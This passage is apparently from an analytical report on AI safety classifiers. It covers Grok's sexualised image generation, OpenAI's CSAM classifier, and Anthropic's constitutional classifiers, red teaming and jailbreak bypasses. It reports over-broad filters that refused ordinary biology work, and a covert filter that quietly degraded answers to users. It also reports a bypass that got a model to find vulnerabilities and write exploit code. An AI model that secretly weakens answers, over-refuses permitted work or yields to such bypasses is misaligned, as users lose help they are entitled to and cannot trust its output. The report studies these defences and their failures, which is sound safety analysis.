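The harm can't have taken long to notice, since Grok itself published the pictures. The category of harm wasn't new either. Ofcom said that the images could amount to intimate-image abuse or CSAM, and X already had rules against CSAM and non-consensual nudity. The wording of those rules may not have covered pictures in which Grok put a woman in a bikini, because she isn't nude. Closing that gap requires deciding which images to ban, and xAI could have done that before the launch.

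Detectors also existed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and images a user submits, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI had used image and text classifiers this way since it launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, and it also uses Safety Reasoner for image generation.

Even a mediocre classifier would have helped a lot in this case, because harmful content was common. Suppose an output filter had caught 80% of sexualised images and wrongly blocked 10% of the others. With 65% of images sexualised, its precision would have been about 94%. Over the 11 days it would have stopped about 2.4 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked about 160,000 others.

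Consent is the main difficulty, because no classifier can detect it in a finished picture. A bikini photograph looks the same whether the woman posed for it or a stranger asked an AI to make it. An input filter has more information, since it receives a photograph of a real person together with an instruction such as "remove her clothes". It would still block some people who want to edit their own pictures, and a company has to decide whether that is acceptable.

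X's first restriction, the limit to paying users, required no detection, but the block by country did, which suggests that the company could recognise at least some of the images it wanted to stop. A system that can recognise such an image in Britain can recognise it elsewhere, so the company could have applied the block in other countries and chose not to.

xAI's filters may have been poor, and its engineers may have needed most of the 16 days to improve them. But a company without a working filter can keep a feature switched off until it has one. That makes this mainly a product decision, and a faster way to train classifiers would have changed little. The case for a missing detector would be stronger if xAI had withdrawn photo editing on the first day and spent two weeks building a filter.

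### Whether the restrictions held

The restrictions didn't cover every channel. After 14 January, the separate Grok app reportedly still produced images that undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A hate speech classifier that checks posts but not advertisements fails in the same way.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made content still on the platform. Hosting an old image is a different failure from making a new one. Once someone has identified an image, hash matching can find its copies, so images that stay up for months suggest weak enforcement more than a weak classifier.

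Regulators can put pressure on a company much faster than they can complete a formal investigation. X first restricted the feature four days after Ofcom contacted it. But Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can reach a final one. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

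### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. Most of Grok's sexual images showed adults, so the classifier wouldn't have stopped them, but it addresses the most serious kind.

The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether such an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has such a signal, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The signal can help investigators, who need to know whether there is a real child to find. But it is only an indication, and an AI-altered photograph can also show a real child.

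NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, which OpenAI used to train and test the classifier. OpenAI (2026) documented the work in a model card, a standard description of a model's data, performance and limits. Researchers had been asking for such documents for some time, and ROOST calls this one the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is not neutral, since OpenAI chose ROOST's review software, Coop, as a launch partner.

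The most important result in the card is that detection of abuse images varies by race. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the miss rate of 10% to 16% for the other groups.

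As with low-resource languages, a lower threshold may be enough if the classifier still ranks these images above harmless ones. Otherwise OpenAI needs more or better training examples. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, but nobody can check because those companies publish no model cards. The researchers also point out that American racial categories don't reliably describe what a person looks like.

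For live use, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images and find about the same number of abusive ones. Those two figures imply the third one that OpenAI gives, that a flagged image is about twice as likely to be abusive. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 with the same 100 among them, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. (The starting figure is invented.)

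So on this traffic, the improvement halves the reviewers' work and leaves recall about the same. With fewer false alarms, a company can lower its threshold and catch more of these images with the same staff. The comparison can't show how many images both tools missed.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results, each on a different measure:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
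| --- | --- | --- |
| fal, which runs AI image models for developers | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision, but only above a high threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Precision mixed with the company's own rules on bans |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one type of image |

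The 72% figure is high for such rare content, but a service that generates images may attract more abuse than a site for sharing holiday photos, and the figure excludes all the less certain flags. SafetyKit's 90% is weak evidence about photorealistic AI images, which look quite different from drawings.

The model card covers photographic and AI-generated material. According to ROOST, it says the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video. The card also says precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, for the reasons Axelsson described in 1999. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that the results on ChatGPT uploads may not apply to other services. It also reports that OpenAI requires experts to review flagged images because a score can't establish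 that an image is abusive.

The classifier is free, but OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A small company without such a process has to set one up first, so deployment can take longer than the technical connection alone. Coop provides both review and reporting for free.

### Training on images that are illegal to hold

Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes how this holds back classifier development. Most of the methods that speed up the detection of other harms are unavailable or much harder to use for CSAM.

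A company can't simply collect flagged images and send them to contractors for labelling, because keeping illegal images is a crime. Few-shot learning has the same problem, since keeping even five is illegal. Anthropic and Sangfor used synthetic examples to turn a few attacks into thousands, but doing that here would be worse still, because making a realistic image of this kind is itself an offence in many countries.

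One way around this, which OpenAI used, is to work with an organisation that is legally allowed to hold the material. This gives a developer real examples, but they come from past cases. Images from a new AI tool enter the collection only after someone has found and reported them and staff have processed the report, a delay that no training method can shorten.

A developer can also combine two classifiers trained on lawful pictures, one that estimates age and one that recognises sexual content. But an image gets through if either classifier misses it, as in OpenAI's two-stage checks. Age is also hardest to judge for older teenagers, where the estimate decides whether an image is classed as illegal.

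Written policies are legal to possess, and a model that takes one as input, such as SafeVision, could in principle start classifying images on the first day. But a team still has to test the model on real images to measure its recall.

Some companies limit how long they hold the material. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial classifier developed with the child safety organisation Thorn, describes turning each submitted image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and then permanently deleting the original. The classifier uses only the embedding. A developer that kept only embeddings for training couldn't easily switch to a better image model later, because each model produces its own embeddings and the originals would be gone.

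The law slows testing as well. Outside researchers can't download a test set and repeat OpenAI's measurements, and ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which difficult evaluation and legal constraints discourage companies from publishing results before their competitors do. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of existing tools. Until such a benchmark exists, platforms have no common measure for comparing OpenAI's classifier with those from Google or Thorn, and no independent way to find out which of them still work when a new image generator appears.

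## The launch filters of Claude Fable 5

xAI could have kept Grok's photo editing switched off until it had a working filter. Anthropic took a middle course on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anyone could use it, but its biology filter was so broad that almost every biology question went to a weaker model. A narrower filter followed two months later. Users got the model sooner, and in exchange they put up with many false positives while Anthropic finished the classifier.

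The filter is a constitutional classifier, a design that Anthropic published in January 2025.

### From a written list to a trained filter

Like HaloGuard, a constitutional classifier learns from examples that a language model generates from a constitution, which lists harmful and harmless content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes a constitution for chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list is much longer and includes the chemistry of soap, batteries, fireworks and baking. It also includes topics that share words with the harmful list, such as scaling up farm production or getting into a college laboratory. It even includes other crimes, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier should flag only chemical weapons.

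The team turned the two lists into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests for the items on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. The team varied these texts by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones.
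4. The team added ordinary harmless requests and trained an input filter and an output filter on the whole set.

Peng and colleagues needed at least one observed attack before they could generate variants. This approach starts from a rule, so a team can prepare for a harm that nobody has tried yet, as long as someone has thought of it. Sharma and colleagues say they could adapt their classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses, because nobody had to collect examples by hand.

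The harmless list protects ordinary users from refusals, but Sharma and colleagues found that without it, the classifiers also became worse at stopping attacks. This is probably because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping refusals of harmless requests below a fixed level. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry will give high scores to a lot of it, so the team has to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, which lets more attacks through.

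### Judging an answer before it is finished

An input filter can read the whole request before the model replies. An output filter has to judge an answer before it is complete, because chatbots display text as they write it, and a filter that waited until the end would act only after the user had read everything.

The output filter calculates a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The score *s*ₖ after *k* tokens estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. As soon as a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

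Since one high score is enough to end an answer, what counts in use is the highest score so far, *m*ₖ. Training on *m*ₖ from the start can be unstable, because each correction then affects only the token with the highest score. Sharma and colleagues began with the individual scores and gradually switched over, by training on

(1 − *ω*) *s*ₖ + *ω* *m*ₖ

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

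The system can stop an answer after a user has already seen harmful text. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases (1.17% of attempts) the part that a user would already have seen was harmful. Together with the 3.3% that the system didn't block, this means up to about 4.5% of the attempts could have produced something harmful.

### What the early versions cost

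Anthropic first tested a prototype by red teaming, which means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

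Nobody submitted a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unfiltered one to count. When an answer had to match the unfiltered one, the best jailbreak worked on five. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too high a rate for a commercial product.

An improved version had a longer harmless list, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the prototype's, because the improved version covered only chemical weapons and the paid red teamers never attacked it. The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. When the team applied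 the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

A filter that still leaks can be worth having because a lower chance of success at each step compounds over a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unfiltered model, they assume a 95% chance of success at each step, so the whole project succeeds 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. They assume the filtered model gives full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the whole project succeeds 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, of the time. The real difference is probably much smaller, since the calculation allows no second attempts and a person who fails at one step can usually ask again.

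### The 2026 successor

The first system checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could look for pairs in which neither part seemed harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was safer but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce computing, the team put a probe in front of the larger classifier. Like the activation method tested in low-resource languages, the probe scores the guarded model's internal activations, so it needs almost no extra computing. It checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the classifier. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

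The probe has to score unfinished answers, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is a problem for any filter of this kind. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so the passage about the weapon counts far more than the harmless opening. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word couldn't stop an answer.

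The table compares the systems. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
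| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker, because the result in the last row is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been no better than the first, red teamers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme also found ways to jailbreak the system in the third row across the questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

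Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But the separate filters in their comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

### Why almost all biology was blocked

By early 2026, Anthropic had a filter that took little compute to run and blocked about 1 request in 2,000. It covered a narrow range of weapons questions, and with Fable 5 the company was no longer sure that this coverage was enough.

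The model's abilities had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some filters removed for vetted users. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

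Six teams is a small sample, but the result shows why a list of forbidden weapons questions might no longer be enough. Help that looks like ordinary research could now be valuable to a well-funded weapons programme. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

In this case, the risk grew because the model improved, not because people made a new kind of request or found a new disguise. They had been asking such questions for years. The new boundary was also hard to draw. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out.

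At launch, Anthropic treated biology as sufficient reason to withhold Fable 5, whether or not the request was dangerous. Recognising biology is much easier than recognising dangerous biology. Ordinary examples are plentiful, and the classifier needs little training on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, because it is meant to flag those too. OpenAI's fast biology classifier also looks for the topic, but a slower model then decides which requests are dangerous.

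A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. This fallback is less annoying than a refusal. But developers who built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the launch filters. That average is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, for whom Fable 5 was hardly an improvement on Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

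Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. That estimate can't be tested, but it fits what happened next.

### The narrower filter of August

Anthropic announced the new biology filter on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. The model was unavailable for part of that time because the company withdrew it in June. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. The staff then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it.

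In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

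If the launch filter blocked 95% of biology requests, an assumed but plausible figure, an 85% reduction would leave about 14% of them blocked. The share would be much higher for a professional biologist and lower for a student.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report recall, the share of such requests caught, for either version. The 85% figure measures only how much less the filter flags. Suppose the old filter flagged 100,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous, and the new one flags 15,000. Fallbacks would have fallen by 85% whether the new filter still caught all 100 dangerous requests or only 60.

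Outsiders can fairly easily check for false positives by asking harmless biology questions and counting the fallbacks, since the notice is visible. To measure recall, they would need a collection of dangerous requests and experts to judge them, and publishing such a collection would be risky.

Recall probably fell at least slightly, given how much the old filter blocked. Whether a small loss matters depends on which requests now get through. Clearly dangerous questions still have to pass the older, narrower weapons filter, so the main uncertainty is about research that only an expert would recognise as dangerous.

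### The filter that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a filter for work on frontier language models, including the systems that train them and the chips they run on. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier could stop people who ignore the terms.

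Here Anthropic saved time by making the filter narrow and secret. When it flagged a request, Fable 5 still answered, but the system deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 conversations.

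Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, and criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools for his work in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the practice strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

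Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that the filter would also hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had written that the filter shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. People outside the company couldn't easily check either claim while the filter was invisible.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, by the software developer Willison (2026), reproduces Anthropic's fuller explanation. People can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to Anthropic, an invisible filter can have a narrower target, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

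Weakening an answer without telling the user makes the filter harder to evade. An attacker who gets a notice knows that an attempt has failed and can try another wording, while a slightly worse answer reveals much less. But users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the company loses one of its best sources of corrections. Those users may also rely on the weakened answer, which is worse than knowingly getting one from Opus 4.8.

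Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, as in biology. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifier. It had accepted more false positives in biology too, presumably in both cases because a filter needs a wider margin around what it protects if people can search for its edges.

The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not every objection. Willison welcomed it but said that dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better. Howard's criticism also applies to a visible filter. A more accurate classifier wouldn't satisfy either of them, because they object to blocking this research even when the classifier identifies it correctly.

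### Eleven months with the biology filter off

On 14 August 2026, a week after announcing the narrower biology filter, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its older one had been off for almost a year for a large group of contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the disclosure.

Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms that contractors used, because a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Without logs, the conversations never reached Anthropic's usual reviews, so nobody had much chance of noticing the problem.

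The failure was in coverage, as when Facebook's checks missed hateful advertisements. Better training data or a faster method would have made no difference, because the classifier was already working elsewhere. Anthropic had seen a smaller failure of this kind while red teaming its prototype, when a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

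Contractors may not have been a safer group than the public. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated people its filters are meant to stop. It says such a person could probably have been hired before April 2026, for example as a red teamer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

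The review is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the red teamers. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have had good reason to become a red teamer, because the job involved asking dangerous questions. If four of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. Staff also read only transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

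Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, rated the risk very low while the gap was still open. The company has now changed that rating to low, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the right worry, and suspects that people who get past classifiers often go around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

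In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biology filters able to block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had already lasted several weeks.

Most of what outsiders know about both incidents comes from Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand an external review of the risk report but hasn't done so, according to The Next Web.

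## The cybersecurity filter retrained in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after its public release because of a bypass of its cybersecurity filter. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier. Anthropic and several reporters published dates for most of the events in between, which makes it possible to time the repair of a filter on a deployed frontier model.

### From the report to the release

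Fable 5 launched on 9 June, and that week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filter. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

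On 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

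Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) correctly says the ban lasted 18 days, from the order to its withdrawal. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, gives 19, which is the time until users got Fable 5 back.

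| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and reporting the bypass | 9 to 11 June | About two days at most |
| Government decision | 11 to 12 June | About one day |
| Withdrawal | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. to 10 p.m. | Less than five hours |
| Training the new classifier | Between 12 and 30 June | Not known |
| Outside testing | Before 30 June | Not known |
| Release after the controls ended | 30 June to 1 July | One day |

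Training, testing and negotiation therefore all happened within about 18 days, and Anthropic hasn't said how long each took. Training was probably a small part, given that Sangfor's system needs 16 to 24 hours to completely update a much simpler classifier. It is also unclear how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision to lift the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. The government had not published the original order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders couldn't tell what standard a repaired filter had to meet.

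### What the retrained classifier does

Anthropic described the filter's design in September, in the system card for Fable 5.1. The filter has the same two stages as the constitutional classifiers of early 2026. A probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier. To make the training data, the team started with a collection of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

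In over 99% of cases, the June version blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

That figure measures recall on one known technique. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, retrained filters stopped far fewer attacks once the attacker altered the technique. Anthropic published no comparable figure for altered versions of the technique its filter was retrained on.

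The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the filter before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, which had forced the withdrawal of a model that used the filter. The rating is also little evidence that the repair helped, because it doesn't distinguish between the two versions.

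The retrained filter also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase can affect many conversations. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, one more false alarm per 1,000 would affect 10,000 conversations daily. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, as they do in biology.

### How serious the bypass was

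The dispute over severity depends partly on what the filter is for. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filter should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to assess its security), writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
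| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The filter blocks so much of the third category because Anthropic wants a safety margin, as it does in biology. With a wide margin, people can bypass the filter without reaching anything dangerous, which Anthropic says happened.

Its evidence is that three other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also had eight models attempt the exploit demonstration, and all eight produced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

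This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder problems that Amazon's researchers didn't try. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models and involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use, so at least one of the results seems to belong above the safety margin.

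Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. In response to the comparison with other models, one official said that those on the market hadn't reached Mythos's level, so the government didn't consider them an equal risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. On this view, the risk depends on what an attacker could eventually get from Fable 5, which a demonstration on easy vulnerabilities can't show.

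The two sides also disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Officials called the controls a last resort after they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat.

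The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, and that officials were unhappy about which foreign companies had received Mythos. The government also reportedly suspected a group linked to China of using the bypass. No evidence for this became public, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

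Outside experts mostly thought the response was excessive. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the vulnerabilities were far from the dangerous kind (iClarified, 2026). Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a weaker Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware, and that the government should focus on making systems harder to attack. Some blamed Anthropic's marketing. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it (Kahn, 2026, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

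Press accounts said officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no known method can provide. If that was the standard, retraining would not have met it.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could at least argue about the same thing. Cyber Jailbreak Severity runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four criteria:

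- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum severity rating that reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a fix will take a long time.

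Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would rate CJS-0 or close to it on this scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. Measuring against existing tools is still a sensible way to decide which repairs are urgent, since blocking something that every rival model does protects nobody. But someone has to find out what a jailbreak can do before scoring it, and the June dispute was largely about what this one could do.

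Under the draft, the most severe jailbreaks should get the fastest response. If a jailbreak is causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, for example, the developer should start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic set no deadline for finishing the repair, and no deadlines of any kind for the lower severity levels. Confirming the severity also takes time, and to shorten that delay, the company is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

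One of those channels is a new programme on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for Anthropic to review. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. If these arrangements had existed in June, Amazon's finding might have reached officials along with an assessment of its severity. But the programme depends on people choosing to report, and the withdrawal may have made them less willing to. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

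### Whether a repair in weeks is fast enough

People were exposed to the bypass for about three and a half days, from Fable 5's launch until the evening of 12 June. The 18-day ban added no exposure because the model was offline. If it had stayed online until the new classifier was ready, the exposure would have lasted about three weeks.

A bypass as limited as the one Anthropic describes would have done little harm in three weeks. But three weeks would be far too long to leave open a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of attacks, in a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. An attacker can use a working exploit on the day the model writes it. Clymer and colleagues' one-month grace period assumed harms that take a novice weeks of work, so it doesn't apply here. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic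 expects someone to find one eventually.

Withdrawing a model stops the exposure within hours, but all its users lose access. Users fell back on Opus 4.8 for all their work, including work unrelated to security. The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and politicians in several European countries took the episode as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI. The withdrawal also interrupted security work, because selected organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software. Even the first of them to regain access had gone without it for two weeks.

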